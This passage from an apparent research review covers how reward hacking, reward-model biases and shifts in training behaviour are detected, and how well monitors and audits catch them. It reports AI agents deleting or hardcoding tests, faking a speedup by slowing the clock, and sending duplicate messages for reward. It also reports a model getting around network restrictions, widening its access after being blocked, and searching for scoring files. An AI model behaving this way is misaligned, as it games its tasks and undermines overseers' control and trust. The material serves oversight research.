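Zhang, Wang and colleagues built the Grounded Error Slice Dataset (GESD) to test GH-ESD, using failures that nobody had planted. They ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 photographs and pooled the errors. Three senior researchers studied the errors and defined 42 slices, half of them for detection. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours deciding which errors belonged to each slice.

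The last step in building GESD replaced the models' predictions with the correct answer wherever an error belonged to no slice. This keeps those errors from distorting the scores, but it also removes failures that the experts did not recognize as a pattern. GESD therefore can't show whether a method would find a pattern the experts overlooked.

GH-ESD recovered 90% of the expert-defined slices for object detection, and 74% of the slices it reported were relevant. HiBug2, the method that combines tags, recovered 71%, but only 36% of its thousands of slices were relevant. These figures depend on matching by a language model, which required only that a reported slice be related in meaning to one on the experts' list. GH-ESD also gets most of its good hypotheses from a language model's general knowledge, so its high recall may partly mean that language models produce the same list of difficulties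 as vision researchers.

Newer methods also have better reported results on standard test sets. Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with older methods on four datasets with known weak slices. On average, 78–100% of CB-SLICE's ten top-ranked examples belonged to the right slice, compared with 41–86% for Domino on the same models. But such scores vary greatly between studies. On Waterbirds, which pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, Zhang, Wang and colleagues list a perfect score for Domino, while Konforti and colleagues measured 53% on an ordinary network. One likely reason is that Konforti and colleagues searched data drawn from the training set, in which birds on the "wrong" background are rare.

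CB-SLICE also returned slices that matched none of the known ones. Konforti and colleagues had no list to check these against, so they could judge them only by looking at examples.

### Reward hacks in TRACE

For reward hacking, the equivalent of a planted slice is a transcript known to contain a hack. Deshpande and colleagues published a set of these, TRACE, in January 2026 and used it for the comparison of single and grouped transcripts described earlier. It has 517 coding transcripts, 249 of them benign, and covers 54 types of hack. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, including the user's messages and tool outputs, from a description of the hack each should contain. Three software engineers reviewed them and accepted about 81%.

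Deshpande and colleagues sometimes describe GPT-5.2's 63% on grouped transcripts as the share of hacks detected, but by their own definition it is a macro F1, as is its 45% on single ones. F1 for hacks is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where TP is the number of hacks caught, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of hacks missed. Macro F1 is normally the average of this figure and the same figure for benign transcripts.

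Monitors with very different recall can have the same macro F1. On TRACE's overall mix of 268 hacked and 249 benign transcripts, a monitor that catches 35% of the hacks with no false alarms scores 63%, and so does one that catches every hack but flags two-thirds of the benign transcripts. Random guessing scores about 50%, and GPT-5.2 scored lower than that on single transcripts.

The models seem to have erred mainly by missing hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 raised no false alarms on single transcripts but had very low recall, and its score rose by 34 points when it read transcripts in groups of ten. Models often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result or because the agent had admitted to the shortcut.

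Deshpande and colleagues also scored how well the models named the type of hack. On single transcripts, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Giving them transcripts in groups of five raised scores by about 35%, and groups of ten brought little further gain. Scores were also higher when most of the transcripts in a group were benign.

Models scored 0.6–0.95 at naming hacks that are visible in the syntax, such as a deleted test or an answer hardcoded for one input. They scored 0–0.4 on hacks that can only be recognized by understanding the task's purpose, such as padding code with comments to make it look well documented, or taking the solution from hints in file names. The human reviewers did well on both kinds.

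Some of this gap may come from the test itself. Three of the four examples of reward hacking in the prompt were syntactic (changing tests, hard-coding outputs and tampering with the environment), so the models had much less help with the other hacks. The prompt is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models still dismissed poor solutions as bad engineering when given a more explicit one. The labels are also less certain for hacks that depend on meaning. On style manipulation, for example, the same model gave the same answer in repeated runs only 70% of the time.

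### Why monitors scored higher on MALT

METR had reported much better results in October 2025. Its dataset, MALT, contains 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks, including 103 in which a model hacked the reward without being prompted to. METR gave language models a prompt describing what to look for and had them rate each transcript for reward hacking from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, reached an AUROC of 0.96 (the same measure as the AUC used for the X-rays). At a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of benign runs, the best monitor caught 87% of the hacks.

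The difference in measures accounts for only part of the gap. A monitor with an 87% catch rate and 5% false alarms would have a macro F1 of about 91% on TRACE's mix of transcripts, twice GPT-5.2's score on single transcripts. METR had the advantage of setting the threshold after seeing the ratings, whereas the models on TRACE had to answer yes or no, and a model can rank transcripts well but still answer yes too rarely. Weaker models are an unlikely explanation, since GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5.

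The transcripts probably matter more. METR found its hacks by looking into unusually high scores, searching for words like "cheating" and "exploit", and using some automated classification. These methods favour hacks that are easy to notice. Deshpande and colleagues told their generator to make each hack subtle and to write benign transcripts that take some effort to recognize as benign. METR's main results also compare hacked runs only with fully benign ones, leaving out runs with other odd behaviour, such as giving up early.

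Even on MALT, the monitors missed some blatant cases. One agent was supposed to make a program run faster but instead changed the clock so that time appeared to pass a thousand times more slowly. OpenAI's o4-mini rated this run 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also more of a burden when hacks are rare. In the example of 1,000 rollouts with 50 hacks, this monitor would flag about 43 hacks and 47 honest rollouts. If only seven of the 1,000 were hacks, it would flag about six of them and 50 honest rollouts.

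### Longer transcripts and newer models

Newer models have since replaced those tested on TRACE and MALT. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested several of the newer models as monitors on HackBench, a set of 169 transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research. The typical transcript is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a hack, and the monitor has to identify that command.

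Agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it, so only 41 of the transcripts contain natural hacks. For the other 128, a language model inserted the hacking commands into an honest transcript and edited the later output to match. Two other models checked the results, and people decided the cases where the two disagreed.

| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7% | 72.6% | 64.9% |
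| Muse Wonder | 67.9% | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8% | 68.6% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2% | 57.9% | 50.9% |

These figures are averages over transcripts, and they include recall. On average, the best monitor missed about a quarter of the hacking commands in a transcript. But every transcript contains a hack, so the test does not measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm on a transcript without one. Recall on the natural hacks may also be overestimated, because GPT-5.6 Sol found the candidates for that set, and any hacks it overlooked are missing from the count.

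### Recognizing a hack and discovering one

Recognition means deciding whether a new transcript fits a behaviour that somebody has already described or illustrated with labelled examples, while discovery means finding a behaviour that nobody has described. High recall at recognition is useful once a developer knows what to look for, but is weak evidence that the monitor would detect a new exploit.

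In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector that recognized shortcuts in a small language model's attempts at programming problems, with a near-perfect AUC of 0.997. They collected 173,561 attempts, using prompts that permitted shortcuts, and then trained the detector on the model's internal activations and on simple features of its final files. The evaluation problems were new, but the shortcuts were of the same kinds as the 26,329 labelled examples in the training data. Where the model could edit the tests, 98% of the shortcuts involved changing them, so a detector can do very well here by learning to recognize test edits.

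| Test | What the method is given | What it has to find |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domino's planted slices | Labels and predictions | One weak slice, with no description |
| SpotCheck | Labels and predictions | One to three blind spots, with no description |
| GESD | Object detectors' errors | Slices that experts have already defined |
| TRACE | A definition of reward hacking and four examples | Which transcripts contain a hack, and what it is |
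| MALT | A prompt about reward hacking | Which runs contain a hack |
| HackBench | A transcript that contains a hack | The commands that carry it out |
| HackTrace | Thousands of labelled shortcuts | The same kinds of shortcut on new problems |

The image tests come closest to discovery and had the lowest recall. TRACE falls in between, because the models did not see its list of 54 types. A stricter test for reward hacking would leave one type of hack out of every prompt and training example and measure whether a method still reports it. Researchers can run a similar test on reward models by planting a known bias. For agent transcripts, they can also count how many a person must read before making the first real discovery.

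Planting can also remove the uncertainty about labels. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a way to build loopholes into tasks so that a program can check whether an agent used one. The count of hacks is then exact for those loopholes, though not for any others the agent finds.

### Auditing what the method left out

Developers can also estimate recall on their own data by checking a random sample of the examples a method did not flag. When labelling their data, Jiang and colleagues at first judged only attempts that passed or changed the visible tests. They then audited the rest and found failed shortcuts, such as the model emptying a test file without writing a solution. Judging those groups in full added 8,413 positives, about a quarter of the final total.

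MALT may have a similar gap. METR expects about 6% of the dataset's 8,229 unreviewed "benign" runs to be mislabelled. If all of those runs contain behaviour that METR missed, there are roughly 490 of them, compared with the 171 unprompted runs in which its searches found something. The missed behaviour might not be reward hacking, since MALT also has labels for milder behaviour such as giving up.

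A small audit leaves a lot of uncertainty. In the example of 1,000 rollouts, the monitor that flags 43 of the 50 hacks and 47 honest rollouts leaves 910 unflagged, including seven hacks. A random audit of 100 unflagged rollouts has about a 44% chance of finding no hacks. Finding none would still be compatible with about 25 missed hacks at the 95% confidence level, so the developer could conclude only that recall was probably at least 63%, although it is actually 86%.

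An audit of 300 would find about two of the seven missed hacks on average. The auditor can then use them as starting examples for active slice discovery.

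## Auditing a reward model before training

By the time a hack appears in a transcript, the model has already learned it. When the proxy is a reward model, developers can search it for side effects as soon as it exists, before they train a model against it. If the reward model scores responses higher for a bad property on some kinds of prompt, those prompts are a weak slice of the reward model, and later training can reinforce that property.

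OpenAI missed such a preference in a reward meant to encourage ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to that reward. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt.

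OpenAI identified the reward by comparing outputs for the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward favoured the outputs containing either word. OpenAI could have made a similar comparison before training, but only if someone had thought to check for these words.

### Searching for properties that earn too much reward

*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes a search that generates its own list of properties to test. The search only requires sending responses to the reward model and reading the scores.

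1. Choose a topic, such as requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, and have a language model write prompts about it. Six open-weight models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Show another language model several answers to the same prompt with their scores, and ask which properties separate the high scores from the low ones.
3. Have GPT-5-mini add each property to existing answers, changing as little else as possible.
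4. Measure how the edit changes the reward, and how often a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks the version with the property.
5. Keep the most promising properties, have a language model write four variations of each, and return to step 3. The main search runs for five rounds.
6. Test the survivors on held-out prompts, with edits by three models from different companies and a correction for the number of properties tested.

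The instructions in step 2 do not mention reward models, because mentioning them might lead the language model to repeat biases described in its training data. They also reverse the scores, so the language model looks for signs of poor quality in the answers with the highest rewards. This steers it towards undesirable properties.

The two measurements for a property A are

$$R(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_0)\big],\qquad J(A)=\mathbb{E}\big[j(x,y_1,y_0)\big]$$

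where x is a prompt, y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the property, and r is the reward. The judge's verdict j is 1 if it picks y₁, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it picks y₀. A property counts as a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that it raises the reward but the judge usually picks the version without it.

The search looks for properties with a high R and a low J, so the candidates have no single ranking. Suppose one property has an R of 2 and a J of 0.4, and another has an R of 1 and a J of 0.1. Neither is better on both measures, so the search favours both. A third with an R of 0.5 and a J of 0.3 is worse than the second on both, so the search keeps it only if there is room. The early rounds can also keep a property that lowers the reward, in case a variation does better.

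### Biases in Skywork-V2-8B

Wang and colleagues ran the search on Skywork-V2-8B, an open-weight reward model that led the RewardBench 2 benchmark at the time. The search produced 17 candidates in 7 of the 20 topics they tried. On a final set of unseen prompts, 13 of the 17 significantly raised the reward, and the judge significantly disfavoured 12 of the 17. Ten met both conditions, including the six below. The ranges cover the three editing models, and the last column shows how often the property occurred in the original answers.

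| Topic | Property added | R(A) | J(A) | Already present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political opinions | Triple spaces between words | 1.00 to 1.27 | 0.02 | 0.0% |
| Made-up events | A quotation from a named official or agency, with no source | 1.10 to 1.29 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 1.6% |
| The model's own consciousness | A claim to learn continuously | 0.57 to 0.95 | 0.11 to 0.12 | 10.2% |
| Conspiracy theories | Praise for vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24 to 1.05 | 0.09 to 0.36 | 33.1% |
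| Conspiracy theories | Advice to see a mental health professional if distressed | 2.46 to 3.20 | 0.17 to 0.26 | 6.0% |
| Unethical behaviour | Mistakes that lead to getting caught | 0.12 to 1.87 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 5.5% |

The formula for reward models given earlier turns these differences into probabilities. A gap of 1.2 means the reward model predicts a 77% chance that a person would prefer the response with triple spaces, whereas the judge chose that response 2% of the time.

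The search reached triple spaces by accident. One of the original answers contained a typo, so the first round tested "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the reward by 0.40. A variation, doubled words, lowered it by 0.76. The next variation, extra spacing, raised it by 0.91 and led to triple spaces. The search would have missed this bias if it had discarded every property with a negative first result.

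The search had found a real bias toward unsourced quotations but described it too narrowly. Asked whether an update to the game Elden Ring had secretly allowed PlayStation and PC users to play together, one model answered that it couldn't verify this. The edited answer added a made-up statement from the developer, "No crossplay changes." Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward model favoured invented facts in general, so they wrote a broader description themselves, covering any specific but false details about the fictitious event. These details raised the reward by 2.52, equivalent to a 93% predicted preference, but the judge picked them only 16% of the time.

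### Preferences that appear only on some topics

Before the main search, Wang and colleagues measured how formatting affects the rewards Skywork-V2-8B gives. On 512 varied prompts, turning an answer into a list changed the reward by an average of 0.02 (±0.14). On 64 prompts asking how to do an everyday task, the same change added 2.30. An auditor who tested only the varied prompts would have concluded that lists don't affect the reward. The higher reward for lists isn't necessarily a fault, since numbered steps suit a how-to guide, so the search also needs J(A).

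The triple-space bias varies even more. It added 2.37 to the reward for answers about conspiracy theories and 2.31 for answers about the model's consciousness, but subtracted 2.20 for Python questions and 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics is only 0.07 because the positive and negative effects almost cancel out.

*UNMASK* (2026) reports a similar pattern in RewardBench 2, where each prompt comes with a chosen and a rejected response. An automated search of each section of the benchmark found that length and formatting distinguished rejected responses in the Focus section. In the safety section, the strongest cue was an apologetic refusal. In the section on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate cues was significant, either because none exist or because the search could not express them.

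However, people defined the groups of prompts in both studies. Wang and colleagues wrote the 20 topics by hand, so their search discovers properties within a topic but not the topics. One solution would be to edit a property into answers to many unsorted prompts, record how much the reward changes for each, and use those changes as the score in a slice discovery method such as MCSD.

### A recall test with planted biases

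To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases toward properties that a simple text pattern can detect: opening with a filler such as "Sure", using section headers, and using lists. They made the biased version by adding a fixed bonus to one reward model's score when a response had the property, and made the stand-in for the judge by subtracting the same amount. They added random noise to both scores, then checked whether the language model in step 2 proposed the planted property.

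The language model often proposed the planted property, even when the bonus was small compared with the noise. If the scores carry little information, the language model must be proposing properties for other reasons, such as their being easy to notice. Fillers, headers and lists are common in chatbot answers, so a language model would probably suggest them anyway. A planted preference for something unusual, such as mentions of goblins, would be a harder test.

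Success depended heavily on how often the property occurred in the sampled answers, and was highest when many answers had it and many lacked it. If a property occurs in a fraction p of answers, the chance that n answers to the same prompt include at least one with it and one without it is

$$1-p^{\,n}-(1-p)^{\,n}$$

The language model can't compare answers with and without a property if all ten answers have it or all ten lack it. The chance that ten answers include both kinds is 99.8% for a property that occurs half the time, but only about 10% for one that occurs 1% or 99% of the time.

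The test covers only the first proposals, with ten trials at each setting, so it doesn't measure the recall of the full search. Later variations can reach properties that no sampled answer has, as they did with triple spaces. Wang and colleagues also compared the five-round search with a shallower one and with a single large batch of proposals, testing 320 properties in each case. The five-round search did best and the single batch did worst, but the researchers ran each method only once.

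### Whether an edit changes only one thing

R(A) measures the effect of a property only if the two versions of an answer are otherwise the same. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how rewriting an answer can break this condition. They added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then tested whether the first letter affected a reward model's scores. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. The comparison wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

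Reber and colleagues remedy this by editing twice. GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again. The typos stayed corrected, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives the correct effect, zero. The method works if the editor makes the same kinds of unintended change when adding the property as when removing it, and if those changes affect the reward independently of the property. On several leading reward models, the researchers found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers suggests.

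Wang and colleagues compare an edited answer with the original, the same design that went wrong with the typos. They tell the editors to leave existing mistakes alone and use three editors for the final tests, but the measured effect still sometimes varies widely between editors. Replacing short lines with long ones in lists of TikTok ideas added 6.37 to the reward when GPT-5-mini made the edits, but only 0.27 and 0.99 with the other two. The search used only GPT-5-mini, so it probably favoured properties that happened to score well when that model made the edits. Writing style may be one reason, since *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that reward models systematically reward or penalize responses that resemble the style of particular language models.

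The TikTok property failed the final test, which required an effect with at least two of the three editors. The test applied this rule to the reward and the judge separately. The evidence is weaker for two of the ten confirmed biases, because only one editor's pairs clearly showed both a higher reward and a lower preference from the judge. These two are the list of mistakes that lead to getting caught and the advice to gather evidence for a conspiracy theory.

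A stricter check is to remove the property as well as add it. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o to explain why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They then added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. Both scores changed in the expected direction for only 35–38% of the explanations, depending on the reward model. Smaller models trained on the results of such edits reached 38–48%. Each explanation concerns a single pair of answers, and a property that fails this test on many pairs can still raise the reward on average. But the low success rate shows why a plausible description of a reward model's preferences needs testing.

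### Whether the judge is right

The judge is also a proxy, and the search discards any bias that the judge shares with the reward model. Shared biases are a realistic worry. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found that Skywork-V2-8B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model from the same family as the judge in this search, were both highly susceptible to several biases.

The judge can also reject something reasonable. It ruled against advice to see a mental health professional in roughly four out of five pairs. That advice may sound condescending to someone who only asked about vapour trails, but it could help someone who is frightened. Wang and colleagues removed some candidates by hand, and they argue that the choice of judge matters little because the biases they found are clearly undesirable to people. Their argument is convincing for triple spaces and invented quotations, but less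 so for this advice. People could settle the doubtful cases with only 340 comparisons, 20 for each of the 17 candidates.

### Describing the preference data

A reward model may learn a bias from the human choices it is trained on. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) examine those choices directly. For each pair of responses, they subtract one text embedding from the other, then train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features for each dataset, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A language model then describes each feature from examples, and the researchers keep a description only if it predicts which new pairs activate the feature.

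This first stage doesn't use the human choices. It shows what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the ways in which the two responses differ. If both responses in every pair are equally formal, the data can't show whether people like formality. The second stage estimates expressed preferences, the features that predict which response people chose:

$$P(\text{A chosen})=\sigma(\alpha+\beta_j z_j+\gamma\,\ell)$$

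Here zⱼ is the strength of feature j in response A relative to B, βⱼ is its effect, α is a constant, and ℓ is the difference in length. Including ℓ keeps a preference for long answers from being mistaken for a preference for something else.

Across seven datasets, the short lists of features captured on average 67% of the improvement over guessing that a trained reward model achieves, so they explain much, but not all, of what it learns. The features also revealed conflicts between datasets. On LMArena, a site where users vote between chatbots, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset, even though the refusals were often correct responses to toxic requests. In HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. Developers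 who combine the two datasets therefore give their reward model contradictory training signals about harmful requests.

Some preferences are risky only when a reward model applies them to prompts unlike the ones that produced them. In the Community Alignment dataset, responses that emphasized sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva and colleagues read examples and concluded that the topic was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalize sustainability on questions where it matters, such as ones about home insulation. Scoring pairs of answers to such questions, edited to differ only in whether they emphasize sustainability, would show whether it had.

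The data analysis finds correlations and can suggest properties to test, and edited pairs measure how those properties affect the finished reward model's scores. Edited pairs can also reveal preferences that no human expressed. People comparing chatbot answers presumably saw few with triple spaces, so the reward model may score them higher only because of how it happens to generalize. The data analysis could not find that bias if the training pairs never differed in spacing. It also requires access to the data, and Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding.

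### Which biases a model will learn

An audit may find a bias that the trained model never learns, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. For example, none of the sampled answers on political opinions had triple spaces. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and Reber and colleagues say it is unclear how a reward model's sensitivities carry over to the model trained on it.

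Existing measures of reward models are poor predictors of how training will turn out. The usual measure is ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that this measure treats all mistakes as equally harmful, when some are harmless or even help training. A version that weights mistakes by their likely harm usually correlated better with the trained model's performance, but the correlation was still sometimes weak.

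Language models learn a reward model's biases towards things they already do. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) added examples favouring lists or bold text to a reward model's training data, making up about 1% of it. It then used the reward model to choose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, and trained a language model on those pairs. The language model already favoured bold text and lists, and the training amplified both habits. A reward model trained without the added examples also contributed to the increase, so removing those examples would not have been enough to prevent it.

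It therefore makes sense to draw the audit's samples from the model about to be trained and to rank the confirmed biases by how often each property already occurs. In the results for Skywork-V2-8B, praise for a conspiracy theorist's vigilance would rank near the top, because a third of the original answers on that topic already contained it. Triple spaces would rank last, but a few lines of code can count them in every batch of rollouts once training begins.

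## Watching behaviour change during a training run

An audit of a reward model suggests what training might amplify, but only the training run shows what it does amplify. Developers can find out by comparing early and late checkpoints, as described earlier, in four steps:

1. Sample rollouts from several checkpoints, on the same prompts if possible.
2. Tag each rollout with properties of its text, or have a language model summarize it.
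3. Find the properties that become more or less common as training goes on.
4. Test each one on fresh rollouts from an early and a late checkpoint.

Reinforcement learning already generates rollouts at every step, so the first sample may require no extra generation. However, these rollouts usually come from different prompts at different steps. If the run moves from easy tasks to hard ones, the model's behaviour can seem to change when only the tasks have changed. Transcripts may also get longer during training, which raises the count of almost any phrase, so rates are safer to compare than totals.

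The fresh sample must be fairly large. Suppose a model edits tests in 1% of rollouts early in training and 5% later. By a standard approximation, a single statistical test needs about 220 rollouts from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A Bonferroni correction for 1,000 properties raises that to about 800, and repeated testing across checkpoints raises it further.

Rerunning only part of each slice can save computation. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) does this for updates to AI systems that repair software. It runs a few representative tasks from each slice on the new version, then ranks the slices by how likely they are to have got worse. This ranking found the affected slices sooner than a random order did.

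### Sparse autoencoder features as tags

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies how a language model changed as it learned to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory, form alliances and sometimes betray one another. The researchers trained Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with a version of GRPO that, like Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards.

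The experiment consisted of two training runs of 25 steps each, with 8 groups of 16 rollouts per step, or 6,400 rollouts in total. The model improved in only one of the runs. Most of the analysis used 900 transcripts from that run, 36 from each step. Each transcript was about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, so reading them all was impractical.

The tags came from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had already trained on Gemma 3, a different language model. In its basic form, a sparse autoencoder computes its features z from a model's activations x at one token:

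$$z=\text{ReLU}(Wx+b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training adjusts W and b so that a few non-zero features are enough to reconstruct x. Many of the features then correspond to something a person can name, such as royal titles. This autoencoder has about 262,000 features. Because Gemma processes the transcripts as ordinary text, the method doesn't require access to the weights of the model being trained.

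Yan and colleagues turned the features into hypotheses as follows:

1. They ran the transcripts through Gemma in overlapping chunks and kept up to 100 of the most active features for each token.
2. They ignored text that the agent hadn't written, such as instructions and game updates.
3. For each feature, they reduced a transcript to a single number, such as the feature's highest or total activation.
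4. They measured how strongly that number was correlated with the training step.
5. A language model described the most strongly correlated features from examples and rated how interesting each was, from 1 to 5.
6. They dropped features rated below 3, and a language model grouped the rest by the behaviour they captured.

The grouping step, Meta-Autointerp, helps because a single feature is often too narrow to mean much. For example, four features, including ones for "empire" and royal titles, together showed that the agent was increasingly writing in the style of Napoleon. The "empire" and royal title features rose sharply at step 13.

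The rival method used summaries instead of features. Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized each transcript, then summarized the summaries from each step. Claude Opus 4.5 read the results and proposed ways the agent's behaviour had changed. These hypotheses tended to concern behaviour over a whole game, such as forming alliances against Germany, while the features captured habits of wording and reasoning, such as issuing ultimatums.

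### Testing the hypotheses

Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing which method had produced each one, and found the summary hypotheses the most helpful. Yan and colleagues then tested whether the hypotheses helped language models tell early transcripts from late ones. They showed the models two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five steps and one from the last five, and asked which came earlier or later. The models answered once with the hypothesis and once without it. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved accuracy over 50 pairs.

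| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful by developers | Significantly helped language models | Raised people's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 (90%) | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 (45%) | Not tested |
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 (21%) | 1 of 6 |

The hypotheses that experts liked best were therefore the least likely to pass. This may be partly because the excerpts are only about 0.5% of a transcript, and a pattern that develops over a whole game is hard to see in so little text.

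The 90% is also weaker evidence of change than it looks. If a hypothesis claimed that a behaviour had increased, the researchers chose a late excerpt that showed the behaviour and picked the early one at random. If the behaviour stayed at 10% of excerpts throughout training, a judge relying on the hypothesis would still be right about 95% of the time. So the test mainly shows that a description matches its examples.

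When Yan and colleagues chose both excerpts at random, hypotheses from features raised accuracy by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 8 when they selected one excerpt. The similar results are reassuring, but both gains are small next to the 44 to 53 points they report for three of the best grouped features. The excerpts also came from the run that had suggested the hypotheses, so it is unclear whether a new run would show the same changes.

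The human test involved 32 volunteers and 18 hypotheses. Without a hypothesis, people chose the later excerpt 48% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Accuracy rose to 100% with a hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence and to 83% with one about imperial role-play. It fell to 20% with a hypothesis about foreign languages, because several of the excerpts contained no foreign language. With a summary hypothesis about fewer problems using tools, nobody answered correctly.

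Each of these percentages is based on roughly eight answers. If the hypotheses had been useless, about half would have beaten the baseline by chance, so seven out of twelve is weak evidence for the grouped features as a whole. The large gains and losses are more informative, and suggest that a clear, visible property helps people, while a plausible description that doesn't fit the text can be worse than none.

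Finally, the researchers added ten of the behaviours to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a 14.2% increase that they report as significant (t = 2.91, p = 0.006). But they describe only ten games per condition. If the spreads they give are standard deviations, ten games would give a t of about 2.06, just short of significance. The reported t fits 20 games per condition.

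### A failing run and an unpaid habit

The most useful findings came from comparing the successful and unsuccessful runs and from reading transcripts selected using the features. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9. Yan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 20 features to tell which run a transcript came from. Its AUC was above 0.8 from step 6 and nearly perfect after step 9.

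Most of this came from one feature, which was active when the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game. The agent in the successful run learned to use this tool, while the agent in the other run did not. Any two training runs will differ in some way, so a classifier that can distinguish them doesn't show that either is failing. This feature was a warning because it represented correct use of the tool. A plain count of calls to that tool would probably have revealed the problem just as early, if someone had thought to plot it.

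The other finding was a form of reward hacking. The agent received 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases, a reward meant to encourage negotiation. Gaining a supply centre, a territory that counts towards victory, earned 1, as much as 50 messages. Late in the successful run, the agent began sending duplicate messages. While investigating, the researchers noticed that it was also writing duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned nothing. A search for repeated text confirmed both trends.

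Yan and colleagues conclude that reward hacking can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. GRPO could plausibly cause this, because it reinforces everything in a rollout that scores above the group's mean, including diary entries that accompany the extra messages. But the agent might instead have become more repetitive in general. Retraining without the reward for messages would help distinguish these explanations.

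Yan and colleagues made both discoveries after training had ended, in one game, with one successful and one unsuccessful run. They did not use the features to stop or correct a run in progress, and they leave that test to future work.

### How Anthropic reviews training transcripts

Anthropic looks for such behaviour while its models are still in training. Its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 included a review of behaviour during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes the methods most clearly, with one review based on summaries and another based on the model's activations.

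For the review based on summaries, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from across much of training. Claude Opus 4.6 summarized them in stages and rated each summary for surprising or concerning behaviour. Several researchers read the summaries and related transcripts at many points during training.

| Behaviour | Share of training episodes |
| --- | --- |
| Tried to get around network restrictions to reach the internet | About 0.05% |
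| Succeeded in doing so | About 0.01% |
| Gained more access within its environment after being blocked | About 0.2% |

In the network cases, the model downloaded data that let it shortcut the task. It also gained access in other ways, such as by reaching a command line from an interface meant only for clicking and typing. Instructions not to do this did not always work. The reviewers also saw the model delete failing tests and invent missing data. They found no clear sign of goals unrelated to the task.

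An audit of 100 random transcripts would have had a 95% chance of missing the network attempts. The true rates could be higher than the published ones, which count only behaviour found through the summaries.

The review based on activations used a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own activations, so it could pick up information that the model didn't put into words. Researchers chose features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress, and added others that they had noticed while reading transcripts. They then did the following:

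1. They sampled transcripts periodically and recorded the highest activation of each feature.
2. They flagged a transcript if that activation was in the top 1% relative to a reference set.
3. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters.
4. They removed clusters with innocent explanations, such as fiction in which a character deceives someone.
5. They read the most concerning clusters themselves.

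In one flagged transcript, a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active as the model searched for files about how its work would be scored. It eventually found them. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active as it considered emptying them. The workaround was a valid solution, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions more generally.

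Anthropic presents these as a few examples out of many and gives no rates for them. The top-1% rule also can't measure how common a behaviour is. If 5% of the reference transcripts strongly activate a feature, the cut-off falls among them, and about four-fifths of the cases in a new sample with the same rate will go unflagged. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems it found using the features, but never used the features directly as a training signal.

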